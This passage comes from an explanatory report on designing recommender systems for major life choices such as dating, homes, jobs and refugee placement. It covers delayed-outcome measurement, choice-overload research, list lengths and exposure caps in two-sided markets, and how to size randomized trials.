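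In simulations with real listening records, this method did only slightly worse than an imaginary one that saw all 60 days immediately. A version that learned only from whether people returned the next day kept choosing the wrong shows however much data it had. Without the knowledge from older shows, the method did about as badly as one that waited for complete results.

Spotify then tested the idea on hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both versions of the recommender multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days they would then be expected to listen, much as Bied and colleagues multiply the chance of getting a job by its value. The existing version estimated listening days only from complete 60-day records, while the new one also used partial records. For recently released shows, listening time over 60 days rose by more than 50% per recommendation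 displayed. Across all shows it rose by more than 10%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows. The new version, as tested, didn't deliberately recommend uncertain shows to learn about them, so the gain came from using partial records.

### Why delays of years are harder

Five years is about thirty times as long as Spotify's delay. To learn how the first months of a relationship predict the fifth year, a dating app would need complete records of couples who met at least five years ago. Since then, the app will have changed its ranking and attracted different users. Conditions in the housing market also change. A buyer who was happy with a remote house while she worked from home may regret it once her employer wants her back in the office, and old records can't show how often that will happen to today's buyers.

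A property site would also have far less evidence about each option than Spotify has. Half of the podcasts in Zhang and colleagues' data had at least 5,800 listener records, so Spotify could learn about individual shows. A flat may have one new occupant in five years, so a property site would have to learn from general features, such as size and street noise, and would miss whatever makes that flat unusual.

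People also often leave a service before their outcomes are recorded. When someone stops listening to a podcast, Spotify records zero days of listening, which is the outcome it wants to measure. On a job site or a dating app, inactivity can mean either success or failure. Standard methods for censored data assume that people who leave have the same prospects as similar people who remain, which is hard to believe here. Sigerson and colleagues note that even short tests can miss users who are inactive while the test runs. On a dating app, those users include the couples whose outcomes are most important to measure.

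### What can be predicted before two people meet

Even perfect records of late outcomes would be of limited use for ranking if nothing known beforehand predicted them. Psychologists have studied this question most closely for romantic attraction. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is romantic desire predictable?*, analysed two speed-dating studies in which single people answered more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences before they met. The analysis divides person i's desire for person j into parts:

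desire = aᵢ + bⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much i tends to desire others, bⱼ is how much others tend to desire j, and rᵢⱼ is the part of i's desire for j that is specific to that pair. A machine-learning model predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in a and 7% to 27% of the variation in b, but it could not predict r from any combination of the answers.

That is a serious problem for matchmaking. Suppose two women will each meet one of two men. Swapping the men leaves the total of the a's and b's the same, so only r can make one pairing better overall than the other. A dating app that predicts b can identify only who is popular. However, the studies measured attraction after a few minutes, and a model trained on far more people or on their behavior might do better than one that relied on questionnaires.

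More can be predicted once two people are a couple. In 2020, Joel and co-authors combined 43 studies that had followed more than 11,000 couples. People's answers about the relationship itself, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in relationship quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Individual traits such as life satisfaction and anxiety predicted 21% and 12%. Those traits and the partner's answers did not improve predictions that already used a person's own view of the relationship. Almost nothing predicted whether a relationship would get better or worse.

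Even the 45% may overstate how well the method works. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* that one general factor accounts for most of the variation across 34 common relationship measures. Someone who is happy with her partner tends to give favorable answers about commitment, appreciation and much else. Using one of these answers to predict another therefore partly means measuring the same thing twice, and a dating app would gain little by adding more such questions to its surveys.

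Watching couples interact may add information that surveys miss. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, recorded the emotions of 101 couples during a positive and a negative conversation. How much each partner's emotions varied in the positive conversation, and how closely they followed the other partner's, helped to predict which couples would separate within two years. Emotions in the negative conversation did not help to predict separation. Only 17 couples separated, so the finding needs further testing before an app could use it as a measure.

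A surrogate index can still work if it predicts poorly for individual couples, because an operator comparing two rankings only needs it to be right on average over thousands of couples. But the operator can't use the same weak predictions to tell a user which of two strangers she should marry. A dating app might do better to make first meetings easy to arrange and then learn from what people report. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) shows that such reports can be collected before a relationship is official. Over seven months, 208 single people gave 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners.

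### Asking users how it went

In October 2018, the dating app Hinge began asking people about their first dates through a feature called "We Met." Justin McLeod, its chief executive, told VentureBeat that dating apps could follow people only as far as a match and couldn't tell how their dates went. According to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature*, people saw a survey of at most two questions when they opened the app four days after exchanging phone numbers. Hinge asks whether they went on a date and whether the date is the type of person they would like to see again, and takes a "no" into account in later recommendations. Early versions had more questions, but McLeod said the answers were much the same, with chemistry and conversation deciding how a date went.

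Engadget (2018) reported that in Hinge's early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. Hinge did not say what share of people answered the survey. The survey would have missed anyone who stopped opening the app after exchanging numbers and anyone who arranged a date without exchanging numbers in the app. Some people who had a bad date may also have preferred not to report it.

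Suppose the app surveys one person from each of 1,000 first dates, and half of these people want a second date. If 60% of those who want a second date respond, but only 25% of the others do, the app receives 300 positive answers and 125 negative ones. It would report that 71% want a second date. From the answers alone, it could conclude only that the true share is between 30% (if everyone who didn't respond would have said no) and 87.5% (if they would all have said yes).

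This bias matters less if it is the same for every ranking, because the operator mainly wants to know which ranking is better. But a ranking that produces more lasting couples also leads more people to delete the app, so more of its best results may go uncounted. Hinge planned to combine the survey answers with records of deleted accounts and longer email surveys, according to Global Dating Insights' *‘We Met’ Gives Hinge Feedback on Users’ First Dates*. It now also surveys people who aren't currently using the app.

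Asking both people about a date also helps. If each has a 40% chance of answering and they decide independently, the app gets at least one answer for 64% of dates instead of 40%. An operator could also randomly choose a few hundred of the people who didn't answer, and pay them or telephone them until most reply. Their answers would show how far the larger sample can be trusted. The same approach would work a year or five years later, but the operator would need to ask for permission and long-lasting contact details while people were still using the app.

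### Refugee placement, where an authority records the outcome

Some public bodies can learn late outcomes without asking anyone. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposes using employment records to decide where refugees should live. Its algorithm learns from past cases to predict how likely a person with given characteristics is to find work in each location. It then assigns people to locations so that as many as possible find work, without exceeding any location's capacity.

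Suppose two refugees arrive, and Geneva and Zurich have one place each. The first has a 40% chance of finding work in Geneva and 20% in Zurich. The second has a 35% chance in Geneva and 30% in Zurich. Both would do better in Geneva, but sending the first there and the second to Zurich gives an average chance of 35%, compared with 27.5% the other way round. The gain depends on how well each person fits each place. Joel and colleagues could not predict this kind of fit for couples, but it seems more predictable for employment, perhaps because language and local industries explain much of it.

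Bansak and colleagues backtested the algorithm by applying it to people the authorities had already placed. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the research group behind the work, reports that the American version was trained on data from more than 30,000 refugees placed between 2011 and 2016. Among those who arrived at the end of 2016, the median refugee was predicted to be more than twice as likely to find a job under the algorithm's placements. In Switzerland, the predicted employment rate rose from 15% to 26%. The American figures are themselves based on an early measure, employment 90 days after arrival, whereas the Swiss figures are for the third year.

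Nobody can observe how a refugee sent to Bern would have done in Geneva, so a backtest has to rely on predictions for most of the places the algorithm recommends. If the algorithm picks the place with the highest prediction, it will also tend to pick places where the prediction is too high. The Swiss records were still unusually good for backtesting because the refugees had not chosen where to live. Officials had traditionally assigned them to cantons, the country's regions, to spread the population rather than to find the best fit. On a job board, by contrast, people who move to a city for work may differ in ambition or savings from those who stay, and the log doesn't record those differences.

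Switzerland has since tested the method. According to Stanford University, from 2020 its migration authority gave roughly half of the asylum seekers in a trial a recommendation from a tool called GeoMatch, which aimed to improve their employment prospects after three years. The others went through the usual procedure. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the recommendations increased employment. The main outcome was the share of months in which the adults in a family worked during their first three years. The data came from official registers, so they did not depend on refugees answering a survey.

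The result arrived six years after the trial began and concerns an early version of the tool. Registers also show whether someone works but not whether she likes the job or the town, so they can't be used to decide whose judgement of her welfare should count. Still, a job board or a university could ask users for permission to link their accounts to tax or employment records, which would show what happened to people who never logged in again. A land register would show how soon a home buyer sold. A dating app could learn from marriage and divorce records which marriages had ended, but not whether the surviving ones were happy.

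## Deciding how many options to show

An operator that can predict which homes will suit a buyer still has to decide how many to show her. In Weitzman's search model, an extra option can't hurt because the searcher doesn't have to inspect it. But a long list may put real people off choosing, or leave them less happy with what they choose, which psychologists call choice overload. In dating, hiring and housing, the length of other people's lists matters too, because they may go after the same option.

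### The jam study and what followed

The best-known evidence comes from a tasting table that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up in a California grocery store, with 6 jams on some days and 24 on others. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, recount that 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one. But about 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display, compared with 40% at the small one. Among everyone who walked past, 12% bought a jam when there were 6 on display and 2% when there were 24.

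In another of their experiments, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who saw 30 enjoyed choosing more, but they rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who saw 6. At the end, 12% of those who saw 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who saw 6.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments covering 5,036 participants. The short lists had 7 options on average and the long ones 34. The average effect of a longer list was close to zero, although the results varied widely. Scheibehenne had repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload, and attempts to find it with chocolates and jelly beans had also failed.

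*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely. Overload is more likely when the task is difficult, for example because time is short or each option has many features; when the options are hard to compare, as when several are attractive in different ways; when the chooser doesn't know what she wants; and when she wants to spend as little effort as possible on deciding. After accounting for these conditions, the analysis found a significant overall effect of longer lists. A later review, *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024), adds that people are more prone to overload when they have to choose than when they are only browsing.

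The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, note that nearly all the experiments compare just two list lengths. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, peaking at 5 options for beginners and 30 for experts. An experiment comparing 6 options with 24 would then find overload among beginners and the opposite among experts, and the two effects could easily average to zero. Zhang and Xu show mathematically that the pattern of conflicting results in the literature would be likely only if satisfaction does rise and then fall, with a peak that varies considerably between people or tasks. An operator therefore can't rely on published studies for the right number of options.

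### Why the usual test is weak

Most experiments may also have been too insensitive to detect overload. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2024) notes that researchers usually report overload only if people are more likely to choose nothing from a long list than from a short one. But a long list is more likely to contain something a person wants, so without overload, fewer people should choose nothing from it.

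They illustrate this with the jam study. Suppose a shopper has the same probability p of liking any given jam enough to buy it. The chance that she buys from a table of six is

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.12

which makes p about 2%. With 24 jams, the chance should be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. If only 20% had bought from the large table, the extra jams would have put off almost half of the likely buyers. The usual test would still have counted the rise from 12% to 20% as evidence against overload.

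The 38% figure depends on the assumption that a shopper's opinion of one jam is unrelated to her opinion of the others. If 12% of shoppers like every jam and the rest like none, a table of 24 should sell no more than a table of six. Dean and colleagues avoid this assumption by observing choices from many small sets. Suppose 20% of people buy when only jam A is on offer, and the same is true of B and of C. If 40% buy from any pair, no one likes more than one of the three jams, so at least 60% should buy when all three are available. A result of 50% would reveal overload, even though it is higher than for any smaller set.

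In their own experiment, 1,832 people made 18,320 choices online. Each time, they could keep 7 points, worth $3.50, or switch to an alternative written as a sum in words, such as "two plus six minus four minus three." Of the 12 alternatives, two were worth more than 7 points, one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Everyone chose once from the full set and nine times from small sets of one or two.

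People kept the 7 points in 22.3% of choices from the full set of 12 alternatives. Dean and colleagues' estimates imply that at most 11.4% should have, so the long list seems to have led about one person in nine to miss a better option. People kept the 7 points in 70.7% of choices from the small sets, but this average is high because 55 of the 78 small sets contained nothing worth switching to. In the other 23, people kept the 7 points less often than they did with the full set, so the averages don't show that long lists help. There were signs of overload even in sets with only two alternatives.

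The experiment supports short lists only when they contain a good option. A random pair of alternatives would include a better one just 32% of the time, so most people would do better seeing all 12. A recommender that reliably put one of the two best alternatives in the pair would beat both a random pair and the full list.

Dean and colleagues also applied their test to another team's data on choices among six lotteries and found no overload. They suggest this may be because the default there was obviously worse than the alternatives. If so, a renter whose lease is about to end may cope with a long list better than one who could stay in a tolerable flat.

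### Shoppers, daters and donors

The largest test in a working recommender took place on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites in 2020. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes how the company sent a message to people who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. The message showed that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw it. They were most likely to click and buy when the message showed two products, and the drop with three or four products was larger for expensive items. About two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who didn't start looking.

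These shoppers already had a favorite, and the experiment didn't measure whether buyers were glad they bought. But it shows that overload can begin well below the 24 or 30 options of the early studies. The researchers suspect that people anticipated regretting a wrong choice. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models such a fear in Weitzman's search problem. Its searcher doesn't know how good the boxes are likely to be and wants to keep her greatest possible regret small. She worries about searching the wrong boxes while the best prize is in another. Each added box increases this worry, so she becomes less willing to search at all, especially if the boxes look alike. In this model, a recommendation helps by giving her an obvious place to start.

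In two experiments by Junwen Hu and David Markowitz, single adults who saw more dating profiles were more eager to pursue the person they chose. Dolan (2026) reports both experiments, which had 193 and 342 participants, in *More choices on dating apps actually increase commitment, new study suggests*. Participants answered questions about what they wanted in a partner, then saw either 6 or 31 profiles on one page and chose one person to go on a date with. Those who saw 31 also felt more compatible with the person they chose, which seemed to explain their greater eagerness.

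Hu and Markowitz recorded only immediate reactions to profiles, and the participants had to choose someone. Feeling compatible with a profile may also be a poor guide to feeling compatible with the person, since Joel and colleagues could predict little about which two people would hit it off. The results are evidence against the idea that seeing 31 profiles makes people too picky to want anyone, but they don't show that the couples would have lasted longer.

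In the other study, *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave 2,248 people in Britain real money to keep or donate, and showed them either 5 or 40 local charities. Among people who could give to only one charity, the average donation was 62.9 tokens out of 100 with the short list and 66.3 with the long one, a difference of about four pence. People with the long list were more satisfied but found the decision harder. The paper also reports that more options tended to increase regret, though the abstract doesn't mention this. Marking one charity as the default made no difference to donations.

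In both studies, people thought about their preferences before they saw the options. Donors first picked a cause, such as animal welfare, and then saw only charities working on it. This would have reduced people's uncertainty about what they wanted, which is one of Chernev and colleagues' four conditions. Neither study included a group that skipped this step, so neither shows how much it helped. A property site could easily test this by asking half of its new users to rank what matters to them before they see any homes.

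### Pensions, health plans and schools

The best evidence on a bigger decision than buying jam or donating to charity comes from American workplace pensions, where employees who don't join can lose tax benefits and employer contributions. In *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) studied 793,794 employees in 647 plans. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra investment funds a plan offered. After adjusting for pay, age and other differences, they estimated that about 75% of employees would join a plan with two funds and about 60% would join one with 59.

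Employers chose the menus, so companies with long menus may have differed in ways the adjustments missed. The relationship is also weak near the middle of the range. If it is causal, a plan that cut its menu from 30 funds to 20 would gain only about two members per hundred employees.

People who do join seem to ignore most of a long menu. Jiang and Huberman, in *Offering Versus Choice by 401(k) Plan Participants*, found that they typically used three or four funds, whether the plan offered 4 or 59. But the length of the menu may affect which funds they pick. TIAA's *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior* (2008) describes research in which people with more funds to choose from were more likely to avoid stocks in favor of bond and money market funds. For a young saver, that could matter more than the effort of reading a long menu.

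After one large American employer shortened its 401(k) menu, employees paid lower fees and traded less, which saved them an average of $9,400 over 20 years, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *401(k) Investment Options*. Part of that gain depends on which funds remained, since removing the cheapest funds would also shorten the menu but raise employees' fees.

Health insurance provides less evidence about list length. Kahn, Chernev and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer and managerial goals in assortment choice and design*, review research on Medicare Part D, the American program in which older people choose a private prescription drug plan. People often missed the cheapest plan for their needs, and simple information helped them find it. They also overspent less over time, probably because they gained experience. Buyers of a first home can't count on experience to correct their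 mistakes in the same way. Because the federal government runs Medicare Part D, the menus varied little, and researchers couldn't learn much about the effect of menu design.

There is even less evidence for schools. Misuraca and colleagues list education among the fields in which overload has appeared, but their example is an optional essay, which 74% of students handed in when they could choose from 6 topics and 60% when they could choose from 30. A family faced with a long list of schools can't skip school altogether, but it might settle for the nearest one. An experiment that only counts how many people choose would miss this.

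### What to expect in rare decisions

Choosing a home, a job or a degree meets at least three of Chernev and colleagues' conditions. The task is difficult because sellers and employers set deadlines, each option has many features, and people often have to justify their choice to their family. The options are hard to compare, since one job may pay well while another is close to home. People who have made such a decision at most once are often unsure what they want.

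The fourth condition, wanting to spend little effort, applies less clearly. Most people are willing to work harder to find a home than a jam, which should protect them somewhat. But their goal also changes during the search. Someone getting to know a city's neighbourhoods in January is browsing, and a long list may teach her a lot. By June she may have to choose before her lease ends. She will know better what she wants, which makes a long list easier to handle, but she will also be under more pressure. The research doesn't show which of these changes matters more.

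Hardly any of this research follows people for years. The jam study followed shoppers only until they paid, and Hu and Markowitz measured how participants felt immediately after choosing. This matters because people who get better outcomes can be less satisfied. Misuraca and colleagues describe a study of final-year college students looking for work. Those who tried to find the best possible job got salaries about 20% higher than those content with a good enough one, but they were less satisfied and had more regrets. The study compared students by temperament rather than by the lists they saw, so it can't show what a longer list would do. But it does suggest that an operator who judges list length by satisfaction in the first month could end up steering people towards lower pay.

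### When other people have long lists too

In a two-sided market, list length matters even to people who never feel overloaded. In *Competing by Restricting Choice*, Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim (2017) tried to explain why the American dating site eHarmony could charge over 25% more than its rival Match.com, even though eHarmony limited members to seven new candidates and Match.com let them browse thousands.

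They explain this by two opposing effects. When everyone sees more candidates, a person is more likely to find someone she really likes, which they call the choice effect. But her favorite also sees more candidates and is less likely to choose her, which they call the competition effect. The balance depends on how content she would be to stay single.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. Everyone sees n candidates and gives each a value from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely and independent of one another. Each person may ask out only their favorite, and does so only if they would prefer that person to staying single. Two people become a couple if they ask each other. If everyone values being single at a fraction s of the maximum, the chance that a person's favorite also asks them is

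(1 − sⁿ)/n

The table compares a market in which people dislike being single with one in which they are quite happy alone.

| Value of being single | Candidates each person sees | Chance of becoming a couple | Average gain over staying single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 46% | 22.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10% | 7.1 |
| 80 | 2 | 6% | 0.7 |
| 80 | 10 | 8% | 1.0 |

In Halaburda and colleagues' model, people who dislike being single gain three times as much when everyone sees two candidates as when everyone sees ten. People who are happy alone do slightly better with ten, because they would rarely find anyone good enough among two. The first group therefore pays extra for the site that shows only two. The restriction also works better once they have gathered there, because they are more inclined to accept one another.

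A site that shortens a user's list to reduce competition also needs to shorten the lists of the people she might meet. If one woman in the first market sees two men while everyone else sees ten candidates, her average gain falls from 7.1 to 4.7, because she has less choice and just as much competition.

The model assumes that the site picks candidates at random and that nobody minds long lists, so it can explain the higher price without a clever matching algorithm or choice overload. Either could still be the real reason, and eHarmony itself credited its algorithm.

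### Whose list to lengthen

In a field experiment on one of South Korea's largest dating platforms, researchers divided 6,327 users into four groups and varied how many candidates men and women could view and select, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work. Engagement, measured by how many selections users made, was highest when men could see more candidates, while the number of matches was highest when women could see more.

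When the researchers lengthened the lists on one side, people on that side selected more candidates and people on the other side selected fewer. With more candidates, men became choosier and women became less choosy. Fox School of Business' *The Secret To Making Matches in Two-Sided Markets*, a summary of co-author Jaehwuen Jung's work, likewise concludes that more choice doesn't simply lead to more engagement and matches.

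An operator that tested list length using engagement alone would have given men the longer lists and missed the better way to produce matches. Matches are a more useful measure than engagement, but they don't show whether two people went on a first date. The difference between men and women may be specific to that platform, so a job board can't assume it should lengthen employers' lists rather than applicants'.

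### Choosing who meets whom

Halaburda and colleagues' site limits how many people each user meets, but an operator can also choose whom each user meets. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) models a dating platform that knows each user's type and sets how often every pair of types meets. When two people meet, they learn how much a relationship would be worth, which in this model is the same for both. Each then accepts or waits for someone better, at the risk that a life change will take them off the platform first.

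Arranging the meetings that users would like most may not maximize their total welfare. Suppose a man would be happy with most of the women he meets but occasionally meets one he would like far more. He may turn down the others to wait for someone like her, and some of them will leave the platform without a partner. If the operator never introduced him to women of her type, he would accept someone sooner, and total welfare could be higher.

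No efficient method is likely to find the best set of meeting rates, or even to approximate it beyond a certain accuracy. But Immorlica and colleagues prove that a simple design always achieves at least a quarter of the welfare that the platform could produce if people accepted whatever partner it assigned. The design divides the market into separate groups, each with only one type of person on one side, so people see a narrow range of candidates. In simulations, it often achieved much more than a quarter, and its advantage over random meetings was largest when tastes differed strongly or people had time to meet only a few candidates.

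The guarantee depends on the operator knowing how much each type tends to like every other type, which is plausible for nurses and hospitals but less so for couples. The design also maximizes total welfare, which can conflict with an individual user's interests. The man in the example is worse off because the platform never shows him the women he would most like to meet. An operator that limits options this way would mislead users if it told them they were seeing their best matches.

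### Capping exposure on a Japanese dating platform

A milder approach is to leave people's lists at their usual length but limit how often the same person appears in them. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, tested this on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million users to date. Most of the people who send the first like there are men. The existing system estimates the chance of a match between a man and a woman by multiplying four probabilities:

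P(match) = P(he logs in) × P(he likes her) × P(she logs in) × P(she likes him back)

It then shows each man the women with the highest results. This causes congestion because women who log in often and return many likes appear in many men's lists.

Counting matches hides the problem, since a woman with thirty matches in a day can't get to know thirty men. Sekiya and colleagues therefore count what they call effective dates. They assume that a woman with several matches on the same day picks one at random to get to know better. If she can expect μ matches that day, each match counts as only (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of an effective date, so her total is

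effective dates = 1 − e^(−μ)

This is the chance that she gets at least one match, and it can never exceed 1.

Suppose one woman can expect three matches today and another none. Together they have three matches and 0.95 effective dates. If the platform shows the second woman to some of the men instead, the first might expect 1.5 matches and the second 1. Total matches fall to 2.5, but effective dates rise to 1.41.

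The new method caps the number of likes or matches each woman can expect, not the number of men who see her. A woman who attracts few likes can therefore appear in more lists than one who attracts many. In simulations based on CoupLink's predictions, the caps increased effective dates but reduced total matches.

In the field experiment, the platform introduced the caps in Japan's Kanto region and compared the change there with the change in Kansai and Tokai. Men sent more likes, and the likes were more evenly spread. But across all the women, the chance of a match barely changed, and messaging went down. Sekiya and colleagues traced this to the top 0.1% of their daily records for individual women. Those records had accounted for a disproportionate share of recommendations and likes, very few of which led to a conversation. When those records were excluded, the caps significantly increased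 likes, effective dates and the chance of a match.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The caps affect which women attract the most attention, so leaving out the top records could bias the comparison between regions. The experiment also covered only two weeks of outcomes and had only one treated region, so anything else that changed in Kanto at the same time could have affected the results. Still, the caps seem to have done little harm, because the tiny group of women who lost attention returned many likes but rarely exchanged messages afterward.

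### Setting the length, the batches and the caps

The right length for a first list depends heavily on how good the ranking is. Suppose a buyer's current home is worth 60 to her, and the values of the homes on the market are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a site shows her five at random, and she takes the best one or stays where she is, she ends up with a home worth 84 on average. With 20 homes, the average is 95. Even if the longer list makes some buyers give up and stay put, it is still the better choice unless more than about 32% of buyers do so.

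A short list can be better than a long one when the ranking is good. If the best of the first five homes is on average only one point worse than the best of all 20, the long list is better only if it drives away fewer than about 3% of buyers. In Dean and colleagues' experiment, the long list led about 11% of participants to miss a better option. If home buyers reacted similarly, a site should show five homes if its ranking is good and 20 if it is poor. New sites, and sites that know little about a user, should therefore begin with longer and more varied lists.

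Five to ten options is a sensible first list for a site with a reasonable ranking. This is a judgement, since the studies disagree and none tested homes or jobs. Alibaba's shoppers did best with two products. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of product recommendations, used four after people in a pilot felt overwhelmed by six. For pensions, Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues suggest a menu of ten funds plus an eleventh entry that leads to many more. A menu like this suits life decisions well because it keeps the first page short, while someone who knows exactly what she wants can still go straight to the full catalogue.

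The site can then show further options in batches. In research that Misuraca and colleagues review, people were more satisfied when they saw small sets before large ones, and when they saw options together instead of one at a time. They suggest that people who see options one at a time compare each with an imagined ideal. A dating app could therefore show six profiles side by side instead of asking users to swipe through them, and offer a larger batch to anyone who wants one. It should keep the earlier profiles available so that users don't lose them by asking for more. Where good options go quickly, as with rented flats, the site should show new listings immediately rather than in the next batch.

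The site should also suggest which option to look at first and explain why. Kahn and colleagues report that labels such as "best seller" help people without clear preferences but hinder those who have them, so the suggestion should reflect what the user has told the site. Grouping the options also helps. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which dividing a long list into categories reduced overload even when the category names were meaningless. A property site can easily use more meaningful categories, such as neighbourhood or commuting time.

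Caps should depend on how many people the other side can deal with. If a landlord can show a flat to ten people, and 5% of those who see the listing ask for a viewing, the site should recommend it to about

10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 people

A less attractive flat that only 1% of people ask to view could be recommended to 1,000 people. A degree course with 150 places can have a much higher cap than a flat that only one applicant can take. The site should recalculate the cap as requests arrive, and stop recommending the flat once someone has taken it.

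Without caps, the chances of success in the expected-surplus score will also be wrong, because the site estimates them from applications made before it began steering everyone towards the same vacancies. If a job that used to attract 20 applicants now attracts 200, an applicant's chance may be a tenth of what the model predicts. The cap should limit only recommendations, so that people can still find and apply for the job through an ordinary search. When more people suit a vacancy than the cap allows, the site could recommend it to those with the highest expected surplus, while making sure everyone's list includes some jobs they have a realistic chance of getting.

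## Testing the recommender against what happened to people

An operator's objective, early measures and list lengths all depend on predictions. To find out whether a recommender leaves people better off, the operator has to give it to some people and not to others, then compare what happens to the two groups. Several research teams have done this with job seekers and students, and one economist had people toss a coin over whether to leave a job or a partner.

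### Designing the test

Suppose a dating app wants to know whether a new ranking produces more lasting couples. The app should assign users to the new or old ranking at random, because if they could choose, the keenest might pick the new one and do better just because they are keener. Comparing the two rankings shows which is better, but the app also needs a group without recommendations to learn whether either ranking is better than none. The two small French experiments by Bied and colleagues had no such group.

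Before the test begins, the app's team should write down the main outcome, when they will measure it and whom they will count. If they wait for the results, they can choose among first dates, second dates and relationships, each after three months or six, and one of these will probably look good by chance.

The app should then count everyone it assigned, including people who never matched. Suppose 10,000 people get each ranking. With the old one, 2,000 find a partner through the app, and 1,000 of them are still in that relationship two years later. With the new one, 1,500 find a partner and 900 are still together. The new ranking looks better among people who found a partner (60% still together against 50%), but a smaller share of everyone assigned to it ends up in a lasting relationship (9% against 10%).

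The test must also involve people using the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a controlled study of chatbots with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people struggled to use them effectively. A recommender that predicts good matches on old data can likewise fail if people ignore or misunderstand its suggestions.

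### How many people a test needs

A simple rule gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who have the outcome now, and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If 10% of a dating app's users now find a lasting match and its developers want to detect a rise to 11%, they need 16 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.01² = 14,400 people per group.

The 16 comes from the usual standards for a test, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The difference between the two groups' results has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n, and to meet those standards the true difference must be about 2.8 times the square root of that variance. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which statisticians round up to 16.

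Because the rule divides by d², detecting small effects takes very large groups. Detecting a rise of half a point would take 57,600 people per group. The required sample also grows when people ignore the recommendations. If the new ranking helps those who use it by one point but only half of the group uses it, the average gain is half a point, and the test again needs 57,600 people per group.

Assigning whole towns or local job markets instead of individuals also raises the number of people a test needs, because people in the same place share an economy and tend to have similar results. Statisticians multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each market and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 101 people per market and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is 2, so detecting a one-point rise takes 28,800 people per group. A small dating app may never have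 that many new users. It could join other apps in a shared test, or test only changes likely to have a large effect.

### Three trials with job seekers

Public employment services have enough users for such tests, and their records show who found work. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues emailed French job seekers the names of firms likely to hire them (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, 2024). Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot added a recommender to Sweden's largest online job board (*How can AI improve search and matching?*, 2023). Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested Bob Emploi, a French website that gives job seekers personal advice but no job listings (*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, 2022).

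| Trial | People | What the treated group got | Follow-up | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaghel and colleagues | 533,557 treated, 266,740 control | Emails naming up to eight firms | 4 months | Short-term hires up 0.14 points from about 15%; no significant change in hires overall |
| Le Barbanchon and colleagues | 1.9 million users, treated and control | A personal list of vacancies on the job board | 6 months | About 0.6% higher |
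| Ben Dhia and colleagues | 212,277, of whom 56.3% treated | An invitation to a meeting about Bob Emploi, and three emails | 18 months | None detected |

Behaghel and colleagues chose which of about 40,000 establishments to recommend to each person. Their model favored firms that were likely to hire, whether or not they had advertised, and it accounted for the difficulty of changing occupation and the risk of sending too many people to one firm. Short-term hires rose by about 1% in relative terms, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). By the rule above, detecting a change that small would take about a million people per group, so even this trial was too small to detect it reliably.

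The recommendations were good. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that one application in 143 to a recommended firm led to a hire, compared with one in 386 for applications spread across all the firms on the service's list. But people seldom acted on the recommendations. Job seekers contacted about 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and they would have contacted about 6.2% anyway. The larger problem was getting people to apply, but a designer who saw only the hiring rates would try to improve the ranking.

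The trial ended after four months because France went into its first Covid-19 lockdown. Someone hired for a few weeks in January 2020 might have gone on to a permanent job or been out of work again by the summer, and both outcomes would count the same. Long-term hiring was slightly lower in the treated group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

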